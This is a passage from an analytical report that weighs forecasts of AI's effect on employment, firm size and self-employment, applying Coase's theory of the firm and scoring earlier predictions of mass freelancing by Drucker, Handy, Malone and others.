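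McKinsey expects workers to have trouble moving from the old jobs to the new ones. In *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, Catlin (2026) and his colleague Eric Kutcher estimate that 770,000 people a year will have to move to a different occupational group, 3.6 times the historical rate. Software could take over 80% of the hours worked in office and administrative support, and many of the growing jobs require a credential. An administrative assistant already has many of the skills of a project manager, but may need a degree and a professional certificate to be hired as one.

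Such barriers might push some people into working for themselves, since they can often start a one-person business without a degree. McKinsey instead expects displaced workers to move into healthcare, construction and management, and an aging population to leave too few people to fill the available jobs. If employers are short of staff in 2035, laid-off workers will have less reason to risk their savings on a business.

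Cowen told a conference in May 2026 that "AI will not bring mass unemployment", although he expects most jobs to change. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* that Cowen expects government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits, which make up 40–50% of the economy, to adapt very slowly. If he is right, many of the country's workers have employers that won't cut their payrolls to a fifth by 2035, whatever AI can do.

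### Forecasters in the middle

Metaculus is a website that combines people's probability forecasts into a single crowd forecast. On 5 December 2026, its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* had 61 people forecasting US employment in 2035. Their median forecast was a fall of 2.2% from 2025, slightly smaller than the fall of about 3% they expected when the hub opened. A 2.2% fall from the BLS's total would leave about 166.5 million jobs, almost 10 million fewer than the BLS projects.

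The range around the median is wide. The combined forecast gives a one-in-four chance that employment will fall by more than 11.3%, or about 19 million jobs on the BLS's count, and the same chance that it will rise by more than 4.5%, which would exceed the BLS projection. The forecasters disagree about twice as much on this question as on the hub's typical question.

Metaculus also asked what would happen to employment if AI stopped improving on benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities. The median forecast in that case was a 0.7% rise by 2035. The forecasters therefore seem to attribute a loss of about three percentage points, or roughly 5 million jobs, to continued AI progress. That would be a serious loss, but far smaller than the one Amodei described in 2025.

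The forecasters expect office work to suffer most. Their median forecast is that employment of software developers will fall by 10.4% by 2035, whereas the BLS expects the wider group of computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7.3%. They expect employment to fall by 7.9% for designers and rise by 11.8% for nurses. Even the gloomier forecasters think change may be slow. One of them noted on the Metaculus page that employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve after 2010, though digital cameras had already made their work nearly obsolete.

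The hub has no question on self-employment. Its forecasts for occupations use a BLS survey of employers that leaves out the self-employed, so if a designer left her agency to freelance, the count of designers would fall by one. Some of the expected 7.9% fall could therefore come from the people Diamandis is talking about.

Metaculus' *How many Fortune 500 companies will have fewer than 5000 employees* comes closer to his forecast for large companies. At the start, 30 of the 500 largest US companies by revenue were below that size. In December, the median forecast for 2035 was 56, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 41 to 74. An earlier Metaculus snapshot showed a median of 72 when the hub opened and 62 in June. But the number of forecasters roughly doubled between June and December, so newcomers may have lowered the median without anyone changing their mind.

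An increase from 30 companies to 56 would be modest. If Diamandis were right and companies shrank by 75%, nearly every Fortune 500 company that now has between 5,000 and 20,000 employees would drop below 5,000. The count could also rise without layoffs if, for example, an AI company with a few hundred employees and billions in revenue replaced a retailer with 30,000 on the list. Forecasters cited layoffs and new AI companies as reasons to expect a higher number, and mergers as a reason to expect a lower one.

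### The forecasts side by side

Only the BLS gives a figure for self-employment in 2035, and it assumes that technology will advance no faster than before. No forecaster in the table predicts total employment at large American companies, so that column gives the nearest available measures. The table omits the AI Futures Project because that group forecasts AI's abilities rather than jobs.

| Forecast | Total jobs | Large companies | Self-employment |
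|---|---|---|---|
| Diamandis | 20% fewer to 25% more, implied by his ranges; no year | Companies 75–80% smaller; no year | More; no figure |
| Ismail | No figure | A firm of 500 becomes a firm of 50 by 2036 | No figure |
| Amodei, to Axios | Unemployment of 10–20% between 2026 and 2030 | No figure | No figure |
| Citrini Research (scenario only) | Unemployment of 10.2% in June 2028 | No figure | No figure |
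| Karger and colleagues, if AI progress is rapid | About 10 million jobs lost to AI by 2050 | No figure | No figure |
| Metaculus | 2.2% fewer in 2035 | 56 of the Fortune 500 with under 5,000 staff in 2035, up from 30 | No question |
| Ramírez and colleagues | Over 4 million more within a decade | No figure | No figure |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 176.2 million in 2035, 3.5% more | 4.1% more jobs in the sector that includes head offices | 9.97 million unincorporated in 2035, 1.5% more |

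## Whether cheaper coordination makes firms smaller or larger

The forecast that companies will shrink relies partly on AI making it cheaper to deal with outsiders. But AI can also make a large company cheaper to run, which encourages companies to grow. Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) explained how these effects compete, and economists writing about AI and company size still start from his argument.

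### Where a firm stops growing

Economists in the 1930s usually described prices as organizing the whole economy. If designers earned more in advertising than in publishing, some would move to advertising until the gap closed. Coase pointed out that inside a company, by contrast, a worker changes departments "because he is ordered to do so". He asked why anybody needed a manager if prices could coordinate production.

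His answer was that using the market costs money. A buyer has to find out who sells what and at what price, then negotiate and sign a contract for each purchase. Economists now call these transaction costs, and include the cost of checking the work. An advertising agency could buy every sketch and slogan from a different freelancer, but somebody would have to find the freelancers, agree the fees and chase late work. An employment contract replaces these deals with one. The employee accepts a salary and agrees to follow instructions within limits, which suits an agency that can't know months ahead what its clients will want.

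Coase then had to explain why one giant firm doesn't do everything. He thought that as a firm takes on more tasks, managing them costs more and managers make more mistakes, particularly if the tasks differ or happen in different places. Some people also prefer working for small firms, so a large one may have to pay them more. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more task itself costs as much as buying it on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organize it.

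Coase measured a firm's size by the transactions it organizes, not by its headcount. If the agency replaces a production assistant with software, it employs fewer people but still makes the same advertisements itself, so by Coase's measure it is as large as before. His theory is about what a firm does for itself and what it buys, and doesn't predict how many people the work will need.

### When both costs fall

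Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger, because managers could supervise distant work. He added in a footnote that most inventions make it cheaper both to manage a firm and to use the market, so the effect on size depends on which cost falls more. If the telephone cut the cost of using the market by more, it would make firms smaller.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agency needs 100 tasks done each month. Organizing the first task inside the agency costs $10, and each further task costs $10 more to organize than the one before, because the managers have more to keep track of. Finding a freelancer, agreeing terms and checking the result costs $600 per task. The work itself costs the same either way. The agency does 60 tasks itself and buys the other 40, because organizing a 61st would cost $610.

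| | Organizing the *n*th task inside | Buying a task outside | Tasks inside | Tasks outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 × *n* | $600 | 60 | 40 |
| Market cost falls more | $7.50 × *n* | $300 | 40 | 60 |
| Internal cost falls more | $5 × *n* | $450 | 90 | 10 |
| Both costs fall by half | $5 × *n* | $300 | 60 | 40 |

Coordination gets cheaper in every case, but the agency may shrink, grow or stay the same size. When the cost of managing and the cost of using the market both fall by half, its monthly coordination bill drops from $42,300 to $21,150 and it still does 60 tasks itself. To predict smaller firms, a forecaster has to show that AI reduces the cost of using the market by more than the cost of managing, and Diamandis doesn't compare the two.

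Headcount could still fall in any of these cases. If each of the 60 tasks had its own employee and AI took over 45 of the tasks, the agency would have 15 staff but still do as much work in-house as before.

### What the telegraph did

The telegraph is a useful precedent because it cut both costs and led to both outcomes. Yates (1986) explains in *The Telegraph's Effect on Nineteenth Century Markets and Firms* that news could travel only as fast as people could before the first American line opened in 1844. In 1830, the journey to New Orleans normally took about two weeks. By 1851, telegraph wires connected the whole country east of the Mississippi.

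Traders in wheat and company shares used the telegraph to build national exchanges, because they could describe a share or a grade of wheat in a few words and there were many possible buyers. Meatpackers such as Swift and Armour used the telegraph to run larger companies. They had to move perishable meat in refrigerated railroad cars from Midwestern slaughterhouses to distributors in the East, so they took over distribution and coordinated it by wire.

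Yates explains the difference by how much information a buyer needs before ordering a product and by the product's asset specificity, which means how hard it would be for anyone except the intended buyer to use it. Companies tend to buy simple, widely useful products and make complicated, specialized ones themselves. The agency, for instance, might buy stock illustrations from strangers but keep on staff the designer who knows what a difficult client rejected last year.

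Markets handled more transactions than ever by the end of the century, yet the balance shifted towards large firms. The telegraph was only partly responsible, since railroads and mass production also favored large firms. It contributed indirectly by helping to create a bigger national market, which gave manufacturers a reason to build bigger factories.

### The case for smaller firms

The best-known argument that computers would favor markets appeared the same year in Malone, Yates and Benjamin's *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986), a summary of an article they published in full in 1987. They argued that outside suppliers usually have lower production costs, because they can use the same equipment to serve many buyers, while production inside the firm has lower coordination costs. If computers make coordination cheaper for both, the firm's advantage matters less.

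Suppose freelancers in the agency example can do each task for $100 less than the agency's own staff, perhaps because they do the same job for a dozen agencies. Before AI, the agency would do 50 tasks itself. If AI halved both coordination costs, the agency would do only 40, so work can shift to the market even when both costs fall by the same proportion.

Malone and colleagues pointed to airlines, where the share of bookings made through travel agents rather than airlines' own sales departments doubled from 35% to 70% after computerized reservation systems arrived. They expected firms to keep work that was customized or hard to describe, though they thought computers would make this work easier to buy from other firms too. They also imagined "automated buyers' agents" that would choose flights to suit a traveler's preferences, such as a window or aisle seat.

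Their example also shows that large companies can own the markets that replace them. United and American ran the two reservation systems, and both at first favored their own flights. Rival airlines and the regulator eventually made them stop, but the two companies kept charging other airlines a significant fee to use the systems.

Forty years later, AI agents can do much of what those imaginary ones did. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that collect many quotes at once, negotiate for months, and check that a supplier has done the work. With such agents, a freelance designer could search for a printer as thoroughly as a company with a purchasing department. The paper predicts significant changes in what firms make and what they buy, but not whether firms will get larger or smaller.

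If everyone's AI agent sends out hundreds of job applications or sales pitches, recipients have to spend more time choosing among them, and Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that employers already have this problem. Companies that run online marketplaces may also block outside agents and offer their own, which could steer customers to the products that suit the marketplace. A designer might then save money on finding customers but lose some of it to fees.

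Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued on a Hoover Institution (2026) podcast that AI lowers the minimum efficient scale for work such as consulting by replacing support staff. Minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which a business can produce at competitive cost.

The economist Steven Davis, who interviewed Palagashvili, asked why the same reasoning wouldn't lead to more firms with a few employees. She agreed that it could, and said she hadn't tested for it. Davis said one reason to stay solo is that hiring even one person brings paperwork and headaches that software doesn't. Palagashvili's data on new businesses don't settle the question, since she says they can't establish AI as the main cause.

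Lowering the minimum viable size of a firm also doesn't lower the maximum. If AI makes a one-person consultancy viable, a consultancy of 5,000 people remains viable and can buy the same tools. The solo consultant will take business from the large firm only if it has costs she avoids or if clients want her in particular.

### The case for larger firms

Firms are limited in size in large part because people can exchange information only so fast and some avoid work when nobody is watching. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that software need not have either limit, since it can pass on information almost instantly and designers can, in principle, build it not to shirk. By Coase's reasoning, a firm whose managers can coordinate more work with fewer mistakes should grow.

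Large firms can also spread fixed costs over more sales. A company that spends $10 million a year on its brand, security and legal compliance pays $10 per customer if it has a million customers, and $1,000 if it has ten thousand. If AI makes each extra customer cheaper to serve but doesn't reduce the $10 million, fixed costs become a larger share of the total, which increases the relative advantage of being big.

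AI agents may give large companies another advantage, because the agents' work produces data for training better ones. Hadfield and Koh expect that a company could copy each improvement to all its agents at once, which it can't do with a talented employee's skills. They also describe a model in which AI makes it cheaper to keep unrelated skills in one company, and the economy can then switch suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across industries. These arguments are theoretical and don't measure how much private data helps.

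AI would give large firms little advantage over small ones if they all rented much the same models. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) cites a survey of about 100 Fortune 500 companies in which 94% were using existing general-purpose models and 6% were building specialized ones of their own. Small businesses can rent those general-purpose models too, but they don't have a large company's customer records, and the large company may get better results by feeding those records into the same model.

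In the agency example, suppose such records let the agency's staff do each task for $100 less than freelancers can. The agency would do 70 tasks itself before AI, and 80 after both coordination costs halved. The opposite happened when freelancers were $100 cheaper. Cheaper coordination shifts work to whichever side can do the tasks for less, so much of the disagreement about firm size is about whether large companies or small suppliers will have that advantage.

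Customers also need someone to hold responsible. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that a person or company may have to defend an AI-assisted product, and lower transaction costs don't determine who that will be. Responsibility is harder to assign because the law seldom holds people liable for events they couldn't foresee or control. Hadfield and Koh discuss requiring every AI agent to have a registered person or company that answers for it. If an agent's mistake could cost a client millions, the client might pay more to deal with a company that can afford to compensate it.

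Small sellers can compete on trust by buying insurance, or by selling through a platform that checks them and publishes ratings. Palagashvili says Uber used checks and ratings to persuade people to ride in strangers' cars. Each driver is a one-person business that relies on a large company to win passengers' trust.

Tax rules that AI doesn't alter can also favor larger firms. Coase observed that a sales tax applies to work a firm buys but not to the same work done inside, so it encourages firms to do more themselves. Davis notes in the Hoover Institution podcast that employees in the United States get better tax treatment for health insurance than most people who work for themselves.

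### How many people one manager can help

Managers spend some of their time answering questions, so a tool that answers the easy ones lets each manager look after more people. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) provided the standard model, in which production workers learn to handle common problems and pass harder ones to specialists, so that specialists don't spend time on routine work.

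In the version that Ide and Talamàs use, a worker can solve a share *z* of the problems that come up. Helping with one of the others takes a manager a fraction *h* of the time a worker spends on a whole task. A manager can then support

*n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*))

workers. If *h* is 0.5 and workers solve 75% of problems alone, the manager can support eight of them. If an AI assistant raises that to 90%, the manager can support 20, and the firm goes from nine people to 21. The same workforce would then make up fewer and larger firms.

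Easier communication has a similar effect in the model. Before AI, some people work alone only if getting help is difficult. When *h* falls below a certain level (0.75 in an example where knowledge is spread evenly across the population), everyone does better in a firm with a manager. Easier coordination therefore eliminates independent workers, the opposite of what Diamandis expects.

Ide and Talamàs find different results once AI agents can do jobs by themselves. If agents are about as knowledgeable as ordinary workers, some managers have larger teams, but the most knowledgeable managers have smaller ones, because their AI workers need more help than the excellent people they used to supervise. If agents are as knowledgeable as managers, some managers go back to ordinary work, and those who remain have larger teams.

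But larger teams mean larger corporate headcounts only if their members are human, and some or all of them may be software. With the same *h* and AI agents that solve 75% of problems, one person can supervise eight agents. In the model, this is a firm with a manager and eight workers, but only the manager is on the payroll, and if she owns the firm, it may be one of Diamandis's one-person businesses.

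The model leaves out fixed costs and assumes there is always more work to do, so it can't produce unemployment. In an extension where computing power is so plentiful that work runs out, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed, which is closer to Amodei's forecast.

Other models also produce mixed results. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), as automation of workers' tasks improves, the number of people each manager supervises first falls and then rises, and under some conditions management disappears altogether. In *The Headless Firm* (2026), the best structure also depends on how quickly knowledge in a field goes out of date, so AI could make firms larger in one industry and smaller in another.

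### Firms that invested in AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson measured American companies' investment in AI by using résumés to estimate how many AI specialists they employed. Between 2010 and 2018, sales, employment and stock market value tended to grow faster at companies that added more of these specialists, mainly because those companies introduced more new products.

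Fast-growing companies can afford more specialists, so growth might have caused the AI investment. To check this, the four economists used companies' differing access to graduates of universities strong in AI, and still found that investment had an effect on growth. The growth was mostly at companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

This study is better evidence than any of the models for what AI has done to firms, and it counts against the forecast. But it mostly covers software that makes predictions, such as which customers will buy a product, and its data end four years before ChatGPT. Software that can do a production assistant's work could affect hiring differently. The study also can't show how total employment changed, because a growing company may take business and staff from its competitors.

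### Three changes that can happen separately

"Smaller companies" can mean that large companies employ fewer people, that they account for a smaller share of all sales, or that there are more companies. Diamandis expects companies to shrink and multiply, while Ismail's firm of 50 implies only that companies will employ fewer people. The agency shows how differently these measures can move.

| Event | Agency's headcount | Agency's share of sales to advertisers | Number of businesses |
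|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces half the agency's staff | Falls | Same | Same |
| Designers resign and sell the agency the same designs | Falls | Same | Rises |
| Former staff use AI to win the agency's clients | Probably falls | Falls | Rises |
| The agency uses AI to drive smaller rivals out of business without hiring | Same | Rises | Falls |

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, is a good test because it has few employees for its revenue. Epoch AI, a research organization, uses the company's annual report to calculate revenue of $5.1 million per employee, though Forbes's figures give $4.4 million. At the higher figure, a company could have $10 billion in sales with fewer than 2,000 staff, and each employee would bring in as much as about 86 average American one-person businesses, which take in about $59,000 a year each.

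Nvidia shows that a company can have huge sales and a fairly small workforce. But Nvidia dominates its market, so it isn't an example of large companies losing ground, nor is it evidence that the number of companies is growing. Its headcount is low partly because other companies manufacture its chips. If Nvidia bought those factories, its revenue per employee would fall even though nobody's job had changed.

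High revenue per employee doesn't mean that a company is cutting staff, either. OpenAI and Anthropic also have very high revenue per employee, and Epoch AI estimates their current headcounts by assuming that both have kept hiring at the average rate of the previous six months.

### Whether Coase's argument is dead

Diamandis's Metatrends essay declares that "Coase's law is now dead" because AI agents have "flipped the equation" and made it cheaper to organize work outside a company than inside. Coase's theory predicts that companies would respond to such a change by doing less themselves and buying more. Diamandis expects the same, so he is applying the theory with new assumptions about costs. Better evidence against it would be companies that kept doing everything themselves long after outside suppliers became cheaper.

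His examples, such as AI customer service, fit the forecast less well than he suggests. They make a company cheaper to run, which on Coase's reasoning gives it a reason to take on more work. He also asks what a company means when coordination is "frictionless". If coordination cost nothing either inside or outside a firm, Coase's theory would give no reason to prefer one size of firm over another. Firm size would then depend on fixed costs, private data and liability, which often favor large companies.

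*Structural Dissolution* (2026) argues more carefully that Coase's theory has limits. Coase assumed that separate people have to coordinate, and asked whether a firm or a market could coordinate them more cheaply. The paper argues that this choice disappears if a computer system does the coordinating instead. But somebody would still own the system and decide what it was for. If the owner could use it to direct everyone's work, the result would be very close to what Coase called a firm, and it could be enormous.

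## Earlier forecasts of smaller firms and mass freelancing

In 1986, Malone, Yates and Benjamin argued that computers would shift work from firms to markets. Over the next three decades, management writers, academics and software companies predicted fewer managers, the end of the standard full-time job and a mostly freelance workforce. Several of these predictions included a number and a date, so they can be checked against what happened.

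### Fewer managers by 2008

Peter Drucker, then probably the best-known writer on management, made an unusually precise forecast in *The Coming of the New Organization* (1988). He predicted that within 20 years the typical large business would have fewer than half the levels of management it had then, and "no more than a third the managers".

Drucker's reasoning was close to Ismail's. He thought whole layers of managers neither made decisions nor led anyone. They were "relays" that passed information up and down the company, and computers made them unnecessary. When one large American defense contractor asked what information its top managers needed and where it came from, it found that perhaps six of its 14 levels of management existed only because nobody had asked before. Drucker also pointed to large organizations that had never needed many managers. A few hundred musicians can follow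 one conductor, and the British ran India with no more than 1,000 civil servants, at least 100 of them reporting directly to each provincial secretary.

Drucker expected large companies to need far more specialists, but he did not predict that they would employ fewer people overall.

For about ten years Drucker's forecast looked right. According to the National Academies' *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999), American companies that were hiring and laying off at the same time cut three middle-management jobs for every one they created, while creating five professional and technical jobs for every three they cut. Drucker had described this swap, but the trend didn't last. Prospect's *Nonsense on jobs* (2005) cites a large British research program which found that organizations adding grades outnumbered those removing them by two to one. After the 20 years covered by the forecast, The Irish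 Times' *How we can dismantle bureaucracy and empower employees* judged Drucker "spectacularly wrong". None of these sources directly counts managers at the typical large company, but people would have noticed if two-thirds of them had gone.

### The end of the full-time job

By 1981, Charles Handy, a former Shell executive who had taught at London Business School, had predicted that less than half of the British working population would be in permanent full-time jobs by 2000. The rest would be self-employed, part-time, temporary or out of paid work. That year he gave up a secure post at Windsor Castle to live the way he expected most people would soon have to. He brought the prediction to a much wider audience in *The Age of Unreason* (1989) and later assessed its accuracy himself.

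Handy liked to tell doubters about a 48-year-old advertising executive who had come to his house to complain that there were no jobs left for people his age. While they talked, the electrician repairing the wiring apologized that he couldn't come back for a week because he had too many jobs. Handy thought work in the future would look more like the electrician's.

In *The Elephant and the Flea*, Handy (2002) wrote that his forecast had more than come true, because only 40% of the British labor force had full-time jobs on indefinite contracts in 2000. But according to Prospect, Britain's Trades Union Congress found in 1999 that well over 80% of jobs were permanent, about the same share as in 1984. That figure includes part-time jobs, but more than half of all permanent jobs would have to have been part-time for both numbers to describe the same group of people, which is hard to believe. Handy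 was probably including people without jobs in his total.

Handy's forecast was also easy to meet. In a 1991 interview in *The Future of Work in a Changing World*, he said that 10% of Europeans who wanted work couldn't get it and another third of the workforce worked outside organizations. On that count, only about half of the working population had a job inside an organization, nine years before his deadline. In The Irish Times' *Workers of the world, from now on you're on your own*, he calculated that less than half of Europeans had a normal full-time job by excluding part-timers, temps, the self-employed, people on employment schemes and people looking for work. Part-time employees with permanent contracts and unemployed people therefore counted toward his forecast, though they didn't run businesses.

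Genuine self-employment grew much less. It went from 11% of the British workforce in 1984 to 12.5% by early 2005, and the share of employees in temporary jobs fell from 7.2% to 6% in the last decade of that period. Handy also made a bolder claim in a 1994 book, that "having a proper job inside an organisation will be a minority occupation" before very long. Overell (2004) quoted this in an open letter to him, *Dear Charles, you were wrong*, published in a personnel magazine, and pointed out that Britain had record numbers of employees and fewer self-employed people than in 1990.

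Handy liked to cite the statistic that 67% of British businesses in 1996 had no workers other than the owner. His forecast was about workers, though, not businesses. In a town with two sole traders and a factory employing 500 people, sole traders would make up the same 67% of businesses but only two of the 502 workers.

### Computers, smaller firms and "e-lancers"

Malone later tested his idea with data. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (Brynjolfsson, Malone, Gurbaxani and Kambil, 1994) compared American industries' investment in computers with four measures of firm size, including the average number of employees and average sales per firm. Where industries invested more, average firm size tended to fall afterwards. This supported the forecast of smaller firms, but the data ran only from 1976 to 1989 and covered whole industries, so the study couldn't show whether any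 particular firm had shrunk.

In 1998 Malone and Robert Laubacher, a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took the idea much further in a *Harvard Business Review* article, "The Dawn of the E-Lance Economy". They predicted that e-lancers, freelancers who find and do work over computer networks, would form a team for one project and disband when it was finished. Large companies would no longer be needed to organize much of the work.

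This forecast is hard to score because it has no deadline. Webster (1999), in *BW*, a press release about an MIT conference, says only that the 21st century "may usher in" such an economy. Malone later presented it as a possibility to think about. Malone (2004), in *The Future of Work*, asked readers to imagine that most workers "aren't employees at all", and the slides for a talk by Malone (2005) include a scenario with one to ten people per firm. In a review of the book, Spinuzzi (2006) quotes Malone asking, "what if most businesses consisted of only a single person?" Most US businesses already did in 1997, when the country had 15.4 million one-person businesses, more than twice its number of employer firms. Malone had in mind most *people* working that way, which didn't happen.

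Daniel Pink popularized a similar idea in his bestseller *Free Agent Nation* (2001). Personnel Today, a British trade magazine, blamed Handy and Pink for the belief that a generation was giving up wages to go freelance. It cited official figures showing that 2.5 million people in Britain were self-employed full time, down from 2.6 million a decade earlier. In the United States, Pink's own country, the self-employed share of workers was also lower in 2026 than in 1994.

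Meanwhile, the share of American private employment at firms with 500 or more employees rose from about half in the mid-2000s to 54.1% in 2022, according to the SBA. Erik Brynjolfsson returned to the question with Jin and other new colleagues in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (2023), which offers an explanation in Coase's terms. In the 1980s and 1990s, computers mostly made it cheaper to deal with outsiders. Companies later bought software that handled accounts, staff and stock in one system, and then cloud computing. These cut the cost of managing a company by more than the cost of using the market, which favored large firms again.

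Walmart is their best-known example. Its computerized supply chain made successful stores easy to copy in new towns, and its market share grew from 9% in 1987 to about 30% around 2000.

Brynjolfsson and his new colleagues also studied about 5,000 American firms using Census Bureau records. Firms that invested more in information technology had higher sales and gained market share, and large firms benefited most. The effect on employment was smaller and disappeared when the researchers used methods meant to separate cause from coincidence. They call this result "scale without mass". Their theory therefore explains large firms' growing share of sales better than their growing share of jobs.

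A composition effect may explain part of the contradiction with the 1994 study. If an industry goes from ten firms of 100 people each to one firm of 600 and 40 firms of ten, it still employs 1,000 people, but the average firm shrinks from 100 people to about 24, and most workers end up at the same large employer. Differences between industries, such as manufacturing and retail, may explain some of the rest.

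### Forecasts from surveys of freelancers

In 2010 Intuit, which sells accounting and tax software, forecast that contingent workers would make up 40% of the US workforce by 2020. Contingent workers include temps and part-timers as well as freelancers. In 2015 Intuit raised the forecast to 43%, saying that the share had grown from 17% to 36% in 25 years and that an "on-demand economy" of app-based work would add to the trend.

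The forecast of 43% by 2020 was a stretch even on Intuit's own figures. The share had risen from 17% to 36%, or about 0.8 percentage points a year, and reaching 43% would have taken 1.4 points a year. The 17% starting figure also looks too low. The labor historian Jacoby (1999) put temporary, part-time and contract workers at around 20% of employees in 1997, and the self-employed at another 10%. If his count is comparable with Intuit's, the share rose by only six points in 18 years, and at that rate would have been just under 38% in 2020.

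The self-employed were about 10% of workers both before and after 2020. For Intuit's 40% figure to be right, another 30% of the workforce would have to be contingent workers on somebody's payroll, such as part-time shop assistants and agency temps, who may have insecure jobs but don't run businesses.

Freelancers Union and Upwork's *Freelancing in America* (2017) estimated that 57.3 million Americans were freelancing. It projected that by 2027, now a year away, 86.5 million would be freelancing and 83.4 million would not. The Freelancers Union represents independent workers, and Upwork runs an online marketplace where companies hire them.

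The projection extends recent growth for another ten years. The number of freelancers would have to grow by about 4.2% a year, and the number of workers who do no freelancing would have to fall by 19 million. Pollack and Steward (2017), in *36% of workers engaged in independent work over the last year*, note that the share was 35% the year before. If it kept rising by a point a year, it would reach only 46% in 2027.

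The survey counted as a freelancer anyone who had done supplemental, temporary, project- or contract-based work in the previous 12 months to support themselves, even partly. This includes a designer with an agency job who sells wedding invitations at weekends. The report's conclusion says that people would be more likely than not to do "some kind of freelance work", but the headline of Upwork's press release, *Freelancers predicted to become the U.S. workforce majority within a decade* (2017), omits that qualification. Most readers would take the headline to mean that the majority would make their living by freelancing. For that to happen, about five times as many people would have to be self-employed as the 16.5 million who were in October 2026.

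### Why the predictions missed

The forecasters were right that companies would buy in more of their work, but wrong to expect freelancers rather than other companies to supply it. In the 1991 interview, Handy himself described a company chairman who employed only 20% of the people involved in making his product, while the other 80% worked for "other organizations". If the advertising agency stops employing cleaners and hires a cleaning company, its headcount falls, but the cleaners are still employees, and may now have a much larger employer than before. A study cited by Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues found that, among 549 large public companies, those that used more computer technology did less of their production themselves and outsourced more.

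Companies also found that permanent staff had advantages. According to British research cited by Prospect, employers dealt with unpredictable demand by training staff to do several jobs rather than by hiring and firing. Coase had made a similar argument for employment contracts.

In the United States, workers also depend on an employer for health care, paid leave and pensions, as The American Prospect points out. According to Jacoby, people in nonstandard jobs were one-sixth as likely as full-time staff to get health and pension benefits, and buying health insurance on their own was expensive. Comment's *Guilded Independence* cites a survey of independent workers in New York that found most plans unaffordable even for people earning $100,000 a year. In the 2017 survey, freelancers named unpredictable income, finding work and the lack of benefits as the main drawbacks. Among full-time freelancers,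 63% dipped into their savings at least once a month, compared with 20% of full-time employees.

Some forecasters expected independent workers to need a replacement for the security employers had provided. Malone and Laubacher (2000) suggested that modern guilds could provide it, and Handy imagined agencies that would support people who had left large organizations. But the loss of benefits can't fully explain why forecasts of mass freelancing did badly. British residents keep their public health care when they leave a job, and Handy's forecast still did badly in Britain.

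Broad definitions grouped part-timers, temps and people with sidelines with independent businesses, which made the change look further along than it was. Forecasters therefore started from a third or a half of the workforce and needed only modest growth to predict a majority. The economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger also later cut their own widely quoted estimate of how fast such work had grown.

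Prospect suggests another reason these ideas spread. Journalists, researchers and people in the creative industries, who write most of what others read about work, were going freelance and may have assumed that everyone else was too.

### What they got right

Time called Handy's vision "amazingly prescient", citing the internet and increased outsourcing. That is fair as a judgment about how companies operate. By 2017 it was ordinary for a company to find a designer through a website, hire her for one project and never meet her, which few people expected in 1989. In the 2017 survey, 59% of freelancers had found at least one job online, 17 percentage points more than in 2014.

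The temporary networks that Malone and Laubacher forecast also exist, but large companies often run the marketplaces where people form them, much as United and American ran airline reservation systems.

Handy made his best prediction in 2001, when he looked another 20 years ahead. He called large organizations elephants and independent workers fleas, and expected "many more fleas" and "fewer but even grander elephants". In the United States, both the number of one-person businesses and large firms' share of employment have risen since then. He was less successful if he meant that more people would make their whole living from independent work.

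### The scores

| Forecast | Due | Prediction | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drucker | 2008 | Large firms have under half the management levels and at most a third of the managers | Heavy cuts to middle management in the 1990s, but no lasting fall on that scale | Missed |
| Handy | 2000 | Under half of the British working population in full-time permanent jobs | 40% by his count, but over 80% of jobs were permanent, part-time included | Came true only on his broad count |
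| Malone and Laubacher | No date | Temporary teams of freelancers take over much of large companies' work | Online contracting spread, but large firms' share of jobs rose | Half right |
| Pink | No date | Free agents become a large and growing part of the workforce | US self-employment was 12.2% in 1994 and 10% in 2026 | Missed |
| Intuit | 2020 | 40% of US workers are contingent, later raised to 43% | Self-employment stayed near 10% | Missed as a forecast of independent work |
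| Freelancers Union and Upwork | 2027 | Most US workers do some freelancing | 10% self-employed in October 2026 | Not yet due, and far off if it means main jobs |

Taken at face value, this record counts against forecasts of a boom in independent work by 2035. It is weaker evidence than six independent failures would be, because the forecasters shared much of their reasoning and often used the same broad statistics. People also remember bold predictions better than cautious ones, so the list probably leaves out some cautious forecasts that did well.

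The record counts most strongly against the argument that cheaper coordination will break up large companies. Email, the web and online marketplaces all made it much cheaper to deal with outsiders, yet large firms increased their share of employment over the same decades. Diamandis and Ismail need to explain why AI agents would have the opposite effect. If AI instead followed the pattern Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found, large companies would sell more with about the same number of staff.

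The record of earlier forecasts is less useful against the argument that AI replaces a freelancer's support staff. Earlier software did some of this work. Drucker noted in 1988 that a spreadsheet could do in a few hours investment analyses that had once taken years of clerical work. But a spreadsheet couldn't chase a late invoice or deal with a client's complaint, so a freelancer without staff still had to do most of her own administration. An AI agent that can do these things is a bigger change than anything the earlier forecasters wrote about.

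Demand for employees did not collapse in the periods these forecasts covered, either. Despite recessions, most people who wanted a salaried job could eventually find one, and given that choice they usually took it. If Amodei is right that AI will do much of the work that employers now pay people for, many more people may have to try working for themselves, and past preferences for a steady job will be of little use in predicting how many do.

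## Earlier forecasts of automation and productivity, and AI job forecasts that have come due

Forecasts that machines will leave people without work are older than forecasts of mass freelancing. The target dates of several forecasts of joblessness, and of some recent forecasts about AI, have passed.

### Keynes, Simon and Rifkin

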